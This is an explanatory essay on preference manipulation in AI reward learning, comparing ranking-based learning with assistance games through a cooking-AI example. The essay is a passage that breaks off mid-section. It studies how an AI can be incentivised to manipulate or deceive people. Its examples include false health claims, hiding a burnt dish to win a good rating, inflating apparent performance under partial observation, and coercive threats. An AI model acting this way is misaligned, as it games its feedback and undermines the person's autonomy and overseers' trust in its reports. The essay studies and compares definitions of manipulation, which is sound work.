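# Preference manipulation when an AI learns from rankings and when it learns by working with a person

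## Two ways for an AI to learn what a person wants

Reward learning is a family of methods that AI systems use to infer what a person wants from her behaviour or judgements, rather than from a goal written down by a programmer. Engineers turned to these methods because many goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensors, although a person can recognise a well-scrambled egg.

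While an AI learns about a person by these methods, the person sees, hears or eats what the AI produces, and the experience may change what she wants. Preference manipulation is a bad change of this kind, though people disagree about which changes are bad. How easily an AI can manipulate preferences may depend on how it learns. In one arrangement, the person only ranks the AI's finished work. In another, the two do the job together, and the AI can ask questions and make remarks as they go, which on one view makes manipulation much easier.

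Both ways of learning use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each available action, to every situation the system may meet. A reward function gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. An episode is one complete run of the task. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a series of observations and actions that continues until an end point, after which a new episode starts. Training searches for the policy that earns the most reward on average.

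*On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that cooks for a person who prefers pizza to lasagne, where each episode is one dinner. The essay gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the person values a good pizza at 10, a good lasagne at 6 and a failed dish at 0, and the AI succeeds with pizza 70% of the time and with lasagne 95% of the time. Always cooking pizza then averages a value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 per dinner, while always cooking lasagne averages 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. The AI should therefore cook pizza, even though it fails more often. It can discover its success rates by cooking, but it has to learn from the person how much she values each dish.

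### Learning from rankings

The ranking arrangement is called Reward Learning from Human Preferences, or ranking-based learning for short. Later work mostly follows the version that Christiano and colleagues published, which runs as a loop.

The AI cooks a batch of dinners under its current policy, which may be close to random at the start. The person compares two of them and picks the one she prefers. She may also call them equal, or say she cannot compare them, in which case the pair drops out. If she ranks five dinners at once, the ranking counts as ten pairs. A separate system, the reward model, then adjusts the numbers it gives to dinners to fit her choices as closely as possible. The AI trains against the reward model as if those numbers were the person's own, then cooks a new batch with the improved policy and repeats the process.

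A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the choices to the numbers. Write R(a) for the total reward that the model gives to episode a, and exp for the exponential function:

P(a preferred to b) = exp R(a) / (exp R(a) + exp R(b))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as the gap widens. With a good pizza at 10 and a good lasagne at 6, the formula gives a 98.2% probability that the person picks the pizza. Fitting the model means using the person's choices to estimate the gap. If she picked the pizza in 98 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 98/2, or about 3.9. A neural network is fitted by gradually adjusting it to lower a loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of −log P(the choice she made). A choice adds more to the loss when the model gave it a low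 probability.

The AI needs to know how often the person picks each dish, as well as which she ranks first, because it is not equally good at both. If she valued lasagne at 8, she would still rank pizza above it, but lasagne would be the better dish to attempt, at 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 against 7 for pizza. The AI can distinguish the two cases by how often she picks lasagne, since a gap of 2 in value implies about 12% of comparisons and a gap of 4 implies fewer than 2%. Her choices don't reveal the absolute level of the values. Someone who valued the three outcomes at 110, 106 and 100 would make the same choices as someone who valued them at 10, 6 and 0. This does no harm here, because both sets of numbers favour the same dish. People also make slips, and Christiano and colleagues allow for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. That would lower the share of comparisons in which she picks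 pizza from 98.2% to 93.4%.

The person's part in this is small. In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games, spending three to five seconds on each pair and a total of half an hour to five hours on the work. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that such comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour. The system can partly determine which clips the person sees. Christiano's team trained several reward models and showed the person the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, a method they call crude and that made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz's team instead drew pairs at random, and neither method chose clips for their effect on the person.

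In the original method, unlike in the kitchen example, the contractors judged clips of one to two seconds rather than finished episodes. Ranking whole dinners is closer to the training of chat assistants, where a rater compares complete replies. Judging fragments can mislead the reward model. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives an example from the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. A system trained on people's choices between clips climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, probably because people had favoured clips that led towards the key and the reward model had credited the ladder itself.

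Comparing whole dinners does not quite remove this confusion. As Van Roy observes, a choice between two items on a menu may depend on how each will affect the diner's future health. When a person picks the lasagne, her choice reflects both how much she likes it and what she believes about it, but the Bradley-Terry formula represents both with a single number.

### Learning by working together

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a participant in the task. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act and infers the reward function that would explain the behaviour. But a robot learns little from watching a person brew coffee efficiently. It would learn more if she explained the steps and showed it where the spare supplies are, and if it asked what the button with the puffy steam symbol is for.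 Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not account for this teaching or questioning. The paper therefore defines a game in which the person and the AI both act and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. It calls this game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though "assistance game" has since become the more common name.

The definition has eight parts. The kitchen entries below are one way of filling them in.

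| Part | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What is on the counter and in the oven, and what the two have said so far |
| Aᴴ | The person's actions | Fetch dough, stir, answer, object |
| Aᴿ | The AI's actions | Chop, bake, ask, remark |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | A pizza comes out well 70% of the time |
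| Θ | The possible reward parameters θ, of which only the person sees the true one | "Pizza 10, lasagne 6", or the reverse |
| R | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | The value of the dinner, less the cost of any delay |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know | How common pizza lovers are |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count | How much a good dinner next week matters tonight |

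The game starts with a randomly drawn θ and state, and only the person observes θ. At every step, the person and the AI both see the current state, choose actions, and observe each other's actions. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The AI's reward depends on θ, which it cannot see, so it does better if it learns about θ. The person shares that reward, so she does better if she teaches the AI. The designers do not have to add learning or teaching as separate goals.

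The AI learns by Bayes' rule. It holds a probability for each possible θ. When the person acts, the AI multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that θ would have done the same, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the AI considers only two kinds of diner, equally common: one who values pizza at 10 and lasagne at 6, and one who values pizza at 6 and lasagne at 10. Averaged over the two, each dish is worth 8 if it succeeds, so the AI should cook lasagne, which it rarely spoils. After allowing for spoiled dishes, lasagne is worth 7.6 and pizza 5.6. Now the person takes a ball of dough out of the fridge. If 80% of pizza lovers and 20% of lasagne lovers would do this, the AI's probability that the person is a pizza lover rises from 50% to 80%. The expected values are now almost the same, at 6.44 for pizza and 6.46 for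 lasagne.

The AI can do better by asking the person which dish she would like. If she answers truthfully, it can cook the right dish in either case, for a value of 7 with a pizza lover and 9.5 with a lasagne lover. Weighted by the AI's belief, that averages 7.5. Asking adds roughly one point to the expected value of dinner, so the AI should ask whenever the interruption would reduce that value by less. In Van Roy's retelling of the King Midas story, a genie aware of its own uncertainty would have checked, before granting the wish, whether the king meant food as well.

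In the formal definition, the question is an action like chopping or baking. It is an element of Aᴿ, the answer is an element of Aᴴ, and the AI updates on the answer by the same rule it applied to the dough. A remark that lasagne is the healthier dish is also an element of Aᴿ. The definition doesn't distinguish talk from other actions, or talk that gathers information from talk that does something else.

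How much the AI learns from an action depends on its assumptions about how each kind of person behaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies uses only the current state and the AI's belief about θ, so the AI can forget the order in which the evidence arrived. But it still needs those assumptions to form the belief. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that what a single action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done with a different θ. For example, dough on the counter is weak evidence of what she wants if lasagne lovers also bake bread every evening.

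For years researchers solved assistance games only with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the block-building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, each a different arrangement of blocks. They trained the assistant against a model of human players. Working alone, the simulated human finished about 71% of the target house and placed or removed blocks 200 times. With the assistant's help, the pair finished about 80%, and the human needed only 158 of these actions. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, saw the human break a single block, and removed the rest of the excess itself. But the players in this game cannot speak; they can only move, place blocks, break blocks or wait. Assistance games can include conversation, but this one, the most ambitious test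 so far on this scale, did not, so its results are no evidence about how questions and remarks affect people.

The definition also assumes that the person knows θ. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on the framework as an intern, calls this assumption very weird, because many people cannot tell whether they like durian until they have tried some. The retrospective also reports that assistance games never caught on. By 2022 the default was to train a reward model on human preferences and then train a neural network against it, with no person acting alongside the AI.

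### Ranking as a restricted assistance game

The two arrangements are more closely related than they look. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of CIRL in which the person can only state preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already analysed a game with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase, in which the robot acts by itself.

In their example, a person makes two items in the learning phase, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.45, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, for a reward of 1.1. A robot that started with no idea of θ and assumes she is acting this way concludes that she likes staples a lot. It makes 90 of them, worth 49.5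 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.1, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She comes out ahead by using her first choice to teach the robot, although what she teaches it is not strictly true.

Shah and colleagues generalized the connection in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). They showed that reward learning, in which a system first asks a person questions and then acts on what it has learned, can be expressed as an assistance game with a communication phase followed by an action phase. In the cooking example, the AI can only present two dinners during the communication phase, and the person can only choose between them. Neither action earns any reward. She chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with her true values in place of the model's estimates. During the action phase the AI cooks, and nothing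 the person does has any effect. The AI's best policy is to show her the pairs whose answers will most improve its later cooking, and then to cook whatever has the highest expected value under its resulting beliefs.

In practice, ranking-based learning fits this game only roughly. The usual reward model gives a single estimate rather than the full set of probabilities the game calls for, and training alternates between asking and acting many times. Still, the translation shows how the two arrangements differ. In both, a person's behaviour gives evidence about a hidden θ, but they differ in which actions can reach the person and when. In the ranking kitchen, the AI must finish asking questions before it starts on the real dinner, and every question has the same form. In the shared kitchen, it can wait until the dough appears and then ask about it.

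Some games fall in between. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies assistance games that are "communicative", meaning that the person's actions carry information but don't change the state of the world. In one example, the cooks in an empty restaurant don't know what the next customer will order, and her order will reveal everything at once. Until she arrives, they do best by trading off what looks good on average against their ability to fill a range of orders. If the kitchen serves both pizza and lasagne, it makes sense to heat the oven early. The AI in these games also acts before it has learned anything, so they don't follow the strict sequence of communication and then action.

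Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah's paper with another result, which their own training method relies on. If the person's policy is held constant, finding the AI's best reply is an ordinary single-agent planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. In this calculation, the person is part of the environment, like the oven. The AI works out how she will respond to each thing it might do and picks the action with the best expected consequences. It treats her responses to questions and remarks the same way it treats the oven's response to the dial.

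In the 2016 definition, the person's values, θ, are drawn at random before the first move, and neither player can change them. A remark about healthy eating may change what the person does next, but not how much she values dinner. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences differ from one round to the next, but the entire sequence must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence how they change. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally in the adaptive setting, where that condition no longer holds. Neither definition covers a diner who comes to value lasagne at more than 6 because of something the AI said during cooking.

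## What counts as manipulating a preference

Suppose that after a few evenings in the shared kitchen, the diner who valued pizza at 10 and lasagne at 6 starts asking for lasagne. The AI may have changed what she wants. Any change in what she wants is a preference shift, whatever caused it and whether or not it is good for her. Preference manipulation is a preference shift that the AI brings about illegitimately. But she might also want the same things as before and have a new belief about lasagne. And if she rates a lasagne highly, she may have misjudged it.

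### Wants, beliefs and ratings

Suppose the diner values a dish by multiplying its health score by how much she cares about health, then adding its taste score. She gives pizza 10 for taste and 0 for health, and lasagne 4 for taste and 2 for health. Her weight on health is 1, so pizza has a value of 10 and lasagne has a value of 4 + 1 × 2 = 6. Then the AI remarks that lasagne is the healthier dish. If the remark changes her belief about lasagne and she raises its health score from 2 to 7, its value becomes 4 + 1 × 7 = 11. If the remark instead changes what she wants, so that she cares more about health and her weight rises to 3.5, its value also becomes 4 + 3.5 × 2 = 11.

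Either way, the Bradley-Terry formula now gives a 73% probability that she picks a good lasagne over a good pizza, so we can't tell from her choices between the two dishes which change took place. The new belief is easier to undo than the new weight. With the new belief, she goes back to pizza if she later learns that 2 was the right health score all along, but with the new weight she keeps asking for lasagne.

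An AI can also earn a better rating without changing what she wants or her general beliefs about food. If it burns the bottom of a lasagne and hides the burnt side when serving it, she will rate the lasagne as a good one. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a credible-sounding summary that earns positive feedback although it misses key points. *When Your AIs Deceive You* mathematically analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes ranking-based learning. It shows that when evaluators see only part of what happened, training is guaranteed under certain conditions to produce a system that inflates its apparent performance, goes out of its way to make an impression, or both.

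These distinctions are hard to make in practice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would infer about how she currently evaluates outcomes. Such methods pick up her beliefs, moods and biases along with her wants. For example, a method that assumes people choose well may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. The paper therefore refers to a changing "cognitive state" rather than changing preferences.

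Carroll and colleagues think it strange to call a change of belief a change of reward function, and they doubt that someone who doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten it has changed her preferences. But even if beliefs are modelled separately, the designer still has to choose whose beliefs count. One option is to score each outcome as the person would if she were correctly informed, so that the AI gains nothing by deceiving her.

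### Five cases

Here are five things the cooking AI might do to get the person to choose another dish when she would otherwise have chosen pizza. We assume that each one works.

1. It remarks, truthfully, that lasagne is healthier than pizza.
2. It makes the same remark when it is false.
3. It remarks, truthfully, that most guests choose lasagne.
4. It cooks an exotic recipe that she doubts, and she tries it and loves it.
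5. It never shows her a successful pizza.

Most people would call the recipe harmless and the lie wrong. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate preference change as such from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. A shift is benign if it is permissible and harmful if it is not, but this leaves open how to tell whether a shift is permissible.

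Several of these cases may not change what she wants. The health remarks affect her beliefs, so the lie is strictly deception rather than preference manipulation, even though it is the clearest wrong of the five. The recipe corrects her belief about how a dish tastes, although eating it may also make her start to like it. An AI that never produces a good pizza may change only her options, since she would still take a good pizza if one appeared. The remark about other guests is the most likely to change her wants, if she wants to eat as others do, but she may also take the popularity of lasagne as evidence that it is good here. All five cases are still useful for comparing the tests below, because most of those tests apply to beliefs as well as wants.

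### Why influence alone can't be the test

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues against the simplest rule, which would treat any deliberate effect on the person as manipulation. The paper reports that some researchers have proposed this rule as the cautious option. It objects that almost any AI in contact with people will influence them, and that many are useful only because they do. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises has to change what students believe about maths. Students can also agree to this, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more maths.

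In an assistance game, a rule against affecting the diner would forbid clarifying questions as well as lies. When the AI asks whether she would like pizza or lasagne, it is trying to get her to answer, and it makes her think about lasagne, which may not have been on her mind. The question is useful only if it affects her. Without such questions, the AI would lose one of its main ways of learning what she wants. The rule would also forbid it from warning her that the oven was on fire.

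A workable test has to pick out some influence and leave the rest.

### Intentional and covert influence

Ward and colleagues offer "intentional and covert influence" as one definition of manipulation. An AI doesn't need a mind for its influence to be intentional. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidents. For example, an AI that spoils 30% of its pizzas has a 9% chance of spoiling its first two. If it does, it has no good pizza to show, but only because of bad luck.

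Researchers could look for intent by changing what a behaviour achieves. Carroll and colleagues draw on earlier work that defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In the kitchen, researchers could retrain the AI with a diner who ignores its remarks about health. If the AI then stopped making them, that would suggest it had made them for their effect.

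Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. It matters because she can't consent to influence she doesn't notice, and may fail to resist it. Carroll and colleagues also use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where she knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it, and from coercion, where she knows about it but doesn't agree.

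True statements can be covert too. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell her about real recent crashes. The true health remark might work the same way, because the diner hears it but may not know that the AI makes it because it seldom spoils lasagne. Whether this counts as covert depends on whether she has to be unaware of how the AI makes decisions, how it learned to make them, or the fact that an AI is involved at all. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every context.

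Ward and colleagues count appeals to biases and emotions as covert influence. The remark about other guests would qualify if it works through the diner's wish to fit in. A reader commenting on their post objects that anything can appeal to the biases of the wrong person, so nobody can classify influence as covert without relying on subjective judgement or arbitrary social norms. The objection is partly right, since the same remark can inform one diner and put pressure on another. This makes the test hard to automate, although people manage to apply it to each other.

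### Influence that leaves the person worse off

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) defines manipulation as influencing another agent's actions in a way that lowers her utility, meaning that she does worse by her own values. Influence that leaves her better off counts as cooperation. The definition does not require the influence to be covert.

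The definition covers open threats. In a conference abstract with the same title, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) describe a game in which two people each have an AI that makes vaccines. The people say which of two types they prefer before the AIs make any. One of the AIs can commit to destroying all the vaccines unless the person on the other team withholds her true preference, and her best response is to give in. She knows about the threat, so a definition that required manipulation to be covert would exclude it. Carroll and colleagues would call it coercion rather than manipulation, so the disagreement is partly about words.

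In the discussion Rohin Shah opened under Ward's post, a commenter rejected "affecting the human's brain" as a definition of manipulation because it would prevent all communication. Another participant replied that Ward's definition avoids this by requiring lower utility. The first commenter objected that every action lowers somebody's expected utility from the perspective of Omega, the all-knowing being of decision-theory puzzles, but later narrowed this claim to almost all communication with groups, conceding that it doesn't hold when the AI talks to one person and only her utility counts. For instance, if a true remark about lasagne has a 5% chance of making any given listener worse off, it has a 92% chance of making at least one of 50 listeners worse off.

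We can still use Ward's test in the kitchen case despite the narrowed objection, because there is only one diner. An AI that learns one way of talking and uses it with millions of people is closer to the group case.

Even with one diner, well-meant lies are a problem for the test. The false health remark sends her to lasagne, which averages 5.7 for her, while pizza averages 7. She loses 1.3 points, so the lie counts as manipulation. But if the AI succeeded with pizza only half the time, pizza would average 5, and the same lie would count as cooperation because it left her 0.7 points better off. Carroll and colleagues report the view that even beneficial manipulation often does harm, because it overrides the person's autonomy or rational deliberation. Accepting that view means judging the method of influence as well as the result.

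Whether the diner is better off also depends on which of her values we use. Suppose the remark about other guests changes what she wants, so that lasagne is now worth 11 to her. She has lost 1.3 points by her old values, but by her new ones she gets 0.95 × 11 = 10.45 from lasagne, compared with the 7 she would have got from pizza. Judging whether she is better off overall requires comparing the satisfaction of her earlier and later selves, and Carroll and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that such comparisons are disputed.

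### Departure from how she would have changed anyway

That paper also defines influence in a way that doesn't require anyone to say who is better off. It compares the AI's policy, π, with a baseline policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. Let θ₀, θ₁ and so on be the person's cognitive state at each step. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over these sequences if the AI follows the baseline policy. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

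P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

A third definition concerns incentives. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

Suppose that without the AI, a diner has a 10% chance of coming to prefer lasagne within a year, perhaps because a friend cooks it well. The AI has influenced her if its remarks raise that chance to 40%, or if it lowers the chance to zero by keeping her away from her friend's dinners. Intent doesn't matter, so even an AI that makes remarks at random can influence her.

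This is far too broad as a test of manipulation, because it would count the exotic recipe and the true health remark along with the lie. Carroll and colleagues don't use it that way. They point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

The natural course of events isn't always good either. Carroll and colleagues (2023) ask what to make of people who would have become more polarised without the AI. Penalising an AI for departing from the baseline also gives it an incentive to keep the person there. Ward, Everitt and colleagues warn that such a system may try to stop the person from developing new interests. An AI that keeps the diner away from a friend's lasagne would be an example, if the baseline didn't include that friend.

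It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. For a social media feed, Carroll and colleagues list random posts, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's feed and no platform. In the kitchen, the AI might cook in silence, or it might be absent while the diner cooks for herself. The answer in the fifth case depends on which baseline is used. If the baseline AI cooks nothing, the diner doesn't see a successful pizza from it either, so an AI that never shows her one may leave her preferences as they would have been anyway. If she makes her own pizza in the baseline, the AI has probably influenced her.

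### Her own wishes about how she changes

To judge whether a preference has been manipulated, Franklin and colleagues would consult the person who holds it. People have meta-preferences, which are preferences about what they should prefer. Someone may have racist instincts and wish she didn't. People also have preferences about how their preferences form, which the paper calls preference-change preferences. A diner might be glad to end up liking healthier food but still object if the AI got her there by lying. Drawing on earlier philosophical work, Franklin and colleagues treat subliminal methods as wrong because they leave a person unable to understand why she has her preferences. They consider learning and deliberately working on one's own character acceptable.

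This test can give different answers for different people. One diner wants facts and new dishes but doesn't want to hear what everyone else is eating. She would accept the true health remark and the recipe, but not the remark about other guests. Another diner likes knowing what is popular and would welcome all three. Neither is likely to want lies, or an AI that hides its successful pizzas.

These wishes are hard to identify because people don't always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can influence their answers. Many fields appeal instead to idealised preferences, those the person would have with full information and enough time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that this choice of conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones. A weak meta-preference also shouldn't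 automatically override a strong ordinary one, such as when someone mildly wishes she liked salad but strongly wants pizza.

A platform could ask its users beforehand how much time they want to spend on it next month, or ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues see promise in both questions, but point out that the platform has a conflict of interest and that respecting some wishes may be unethical. Approval after the fact is also weak evidence, because the change may have produced it. For example, the diner who now loves lasagne because other guests do may see nothing wrong with how that happened.

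### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the four tests to the five cases. "Yes" means the AI's action counts as manipulation or, in the baseline column, as influence.

| Case | Intentional and covert | Leaves her worse off | Departs from the baseline | Against her own wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True health remark | Only if a hidden aim is enough | No | Yes, if beliefs count | Probably not |
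| False health remark | Yes | Yes, unless lasagne was the better choice anyway | Yes, if beliefs count | Almost certainly |
| True remark about other guests | Yes, if it works through a bias | By her old values, but not by her new ones | Yes | Depends on the diner |
| Exotic recipe | No | No | Yes | No, if she likes to try new things |
| No successful pizza | Yes, if deliberate | Yes | Depends on the baseline | Probably |

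The lie is the only case that comes close to failing all four tests. The recipe fails only the baseline test, so that test is useful for detecting an influence but a poor guide to what is wrong with it. The remark about other guests is the hardest case because it is true, the diner hears it, and she may end up happier. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on how it influences her and on whether we consider her view before or after the remark.

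An argument by Carroll and colleagues in the 2024 paper suggests that a better formula of the usual kind won't be enough. Bob values being shown conspiracy theories by an AI at −100, but if it shows him some, he becomes a believer and values seeing more at 100. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she values a nudge from her AI trainer at −100. Once a nudge gets her moving, she feels energised and values further nudges at 100. The two problems have the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards. Yet many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, although Carroll and colleagues grant that nudging her could be paternalistic.

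Any rule that uses only those numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike. That includes the baseline test, and Ward's test once someone has decided whether the earlier or the later self's values count. The other two tests can separate them because they use facts missing from the numbers. Bob may not have known what the AI was doing to him, while Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she wanted someone to push her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could include some of these facts by letting a person's reward function score changes to the reward function itself. Someone would still have to ask Diana how she views such changes, preferably before her preferences shift.

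## The argument that richer interaction raises the risk

In three of those five cases, the cooking AI makes a remark. An AI that only submits finished dinners for ranking can't make remarks, so it seems to have fewer ways to change what the diner wants. Felix Hofstätter made a similar argument in August 2022, in the LessWrong essay with the cooking AI. He expects preference manipulation during training to become more dangerous as the person and the AI interact in more complicated ways.

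Hofstätter considers an AI that learns from a diner's rankings. If it never shows her a good pizza, she may eventually be content with lasagne, but he presumes that she would still take a pizza if she could. If the AI instead learns by baking dinner with her, he thinks a remark from it about how healthy or popular a dish is could well change what she wants.

### The premises

The essay is short and informal. Spelled out, its argument needs five premises:

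1. An AI can shift a person's preferences only through what reaches her.
2. Under ranking, only finished episodes reach her.
3. Watching finished episodes does not shift her preferences much.
4. Joint action and questions make room for remarks that do shift them.
5. The AI gains when her preferences become easier to satisfy.

The first four premises imply that the AI has more opportunity to change her preferences in the shared kitchen. The last premise is that the AI also has an incentive to change them, because doing so raises its score. In Hofstätter's example, an AI finds that it can easily convince a person to order toast, and so never has to bake her a cake again.

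"What reaches her" has to include more than words. In a follow-up a month later, *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs*, Hofstätter points out that opening or closing a door may change what someone believes about the next room. Similarly, a cooking AI could use up the cheese and let the diner find the shelf empty.

Although only finished episodes reach her, an episode can contain a message. The AI could write "lasagne is healthier" on the plate in tomato sauce, or the episode could itself be text, such as a chatbot's reply. The contrast between the two kitchens is therefore clearest when the ranked work contains no language.

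The weakest premise is that watching episodes leaves her preferences mostly unchanged. Hofstätter presents it as an assumption and reports no experiment, and two of his own examples count against it. In one, a recommender system shows someone only radical political content, which changes her idea of what is moderate even though the system never talks to her. The other is the exotic recipe. He regards that shift as benign, but it still counts against the premise if it changed more than her belief about the taste. He could plausibly reply that dinners are less persuasive than political videos, but then the premise would depend on what the episodes contain and wouldn't hold for ranking in general.

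### What makes an interaction rich

Hofstätter's word "complicated" covers several properties that designers can vary separately. His argument relies mostly on the kinds of action the AI can take. An AI that works with a person does not necessarily have a wide range of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, for example, cannot speak.

An AI can also influence a person with very few kinds of action. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies someone who is still finding out what she likes. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options, called arms, whose payoffs she can learn only by trying them. In each round, the person tells a robot which arm she would like, the robot pulls one, and she sees the result. The robot influences what she learns about her own tastes by choosing what she tries. The paper argues that this can help, because the pair may do better than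 a person who learns badly by herself.

Interactions also differ in when the AI can act. In a follow-up, Hofstätter calls ranking coarse-grained interaction and the step-by-step play of an assistance game fine-grained. If the AI praises lasagne while the diner is holding the dough, she may change her mind about tonight's dinner, whereas praise after she has eaten can affect only later dinners.

Fine-grained interaction has benefits too. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, observe that people often communicate throughout learning and respond to what they see the learner do. In their experiments, agents learned to share information, seek it and answer questions. The resulting agent could learn from a human user without a reward function or a set of demonstrations, and the human and agent together did significantly better than a human alone.

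A third property is how far the AI adapts to what the person says and does. Suppose half of all diners respond only to remarks about health, and the other half only to those about popularity. An AI with a fixed script and time for one remark succeeds with half of them. If it can first ask what matters to them in a meal, it may succeed with nearly everyone. A fixed script could contain the same remarks, but asking first lets the AI choose the right one for each diner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for complete adaptation, since a policy in their game may depend on everything both players have done so far. Ranking-based learning adapts more slowly, from one batch to the next.

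The number of rounds also matters, and by that measure ranking may be the richer interaction. Ibarz and colleagues describe about 1,000 comparisons as a small amount of feedback. If each comparison raised the value a diner puts on lasagne by 0.005, then 1,000 of them would raise it from 6 to 11, above pizza at 10. Real effects are unlikely to add up so neatly, but many weak influences could in principle match one strong remark. However, cutting the number of rounds can let the AI exploit errors in the reward model. In the Atari experiments, it did so persistently only when the researchers stopped collecting new comparisons, and Ibarz's team concluded that continued human feedback was effective in preventing this.

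Finally, the AI may have learned a little or a lot about the individual. A new assistant might have learned only how common pizza lovers are. After a year of dinners, it might also have learned that this diner agrees to almost anything when she is tired. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices of many raters contains much less information about any one of them.

The table compares typical versions of four designs on these properties. In the second design, the AI picks its questions from a list the designers wrote in advance.

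| Design | Kinds of action | Timing | Adaptation to replies | Rounds | Knowledge of the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking videos of dinners | Showing finished work | After the episodes | Slow, between batches | Often a thousand or more | Little, if raters share one model |
| Fixed menu of questions | Questions from the list | Before or during the task | Choice of the next question | Usually few | Her answers so far |
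| Accepting or rejecting proposals | Suggested changes | During the task | Choice of the next proposal | Up to one per step | An estimate of her tastes from her replies |
| Free conversation | Any question, remark or argument | At any moment | Content and wording | No fixed limit | Whatever she has told it |

These designs can be rich in one respect and poor in another. Ranking gives the AI few kinds of action but often the most rounds. With a fixed list of things to say, the AI can adapt to the diner's answers, but it can't tell her what other guests are eating unless the designers put that on the list. If a question on the list is suggestive, the AI can use it on the diners most likely to give in.

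Accepting or rejecting proposals looks restrictive, because the person has only two possible replies. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, show how much an assistant can do with them. They model a person who finds a large change harder to evaluate than a small one, and who therefore tends to reject it:

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. ΔV is how much better the proposed result is by her own values, and d is how far it is from the current one. The function g converts that distance into a burden of evaluation, ρ sets how heavily the burden counts, and κ sets how decisively she responds. The assistant begins without knowing her values or the other personal quantities. It updates its beliefs about them after each reply, so it can also use its proposals to learn about her.

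In one example from the paper, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, and a proposal at distance d has a burden of d² and a gain in value of d. The person is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2. But her reply reveals the most about ρ at a distance of about 3, where the formula gives only an 18% chance that she accepts. An assistant that plans ahead may therefore propose something it expects her to reject. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under general conditions, the proposal most informative about ρ is one she will probably reject. In their simulations, a planner that looked two steps ahead did better than simpler methods when evaluation was the main obstacle. The person's preferences never change in this model, but each such proposal would also expose a real person to an idea, whether or not she accepted it.

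### The set of preferences the AI can reach

One part of the argument for greater risk can be proved. It needs an assumption missing from the original assistance game, where θ stays the same throughout. Hofstätter's follow-up instead lets the person's reward function at the next step depend on her present one, the state of the world and the AI's action:

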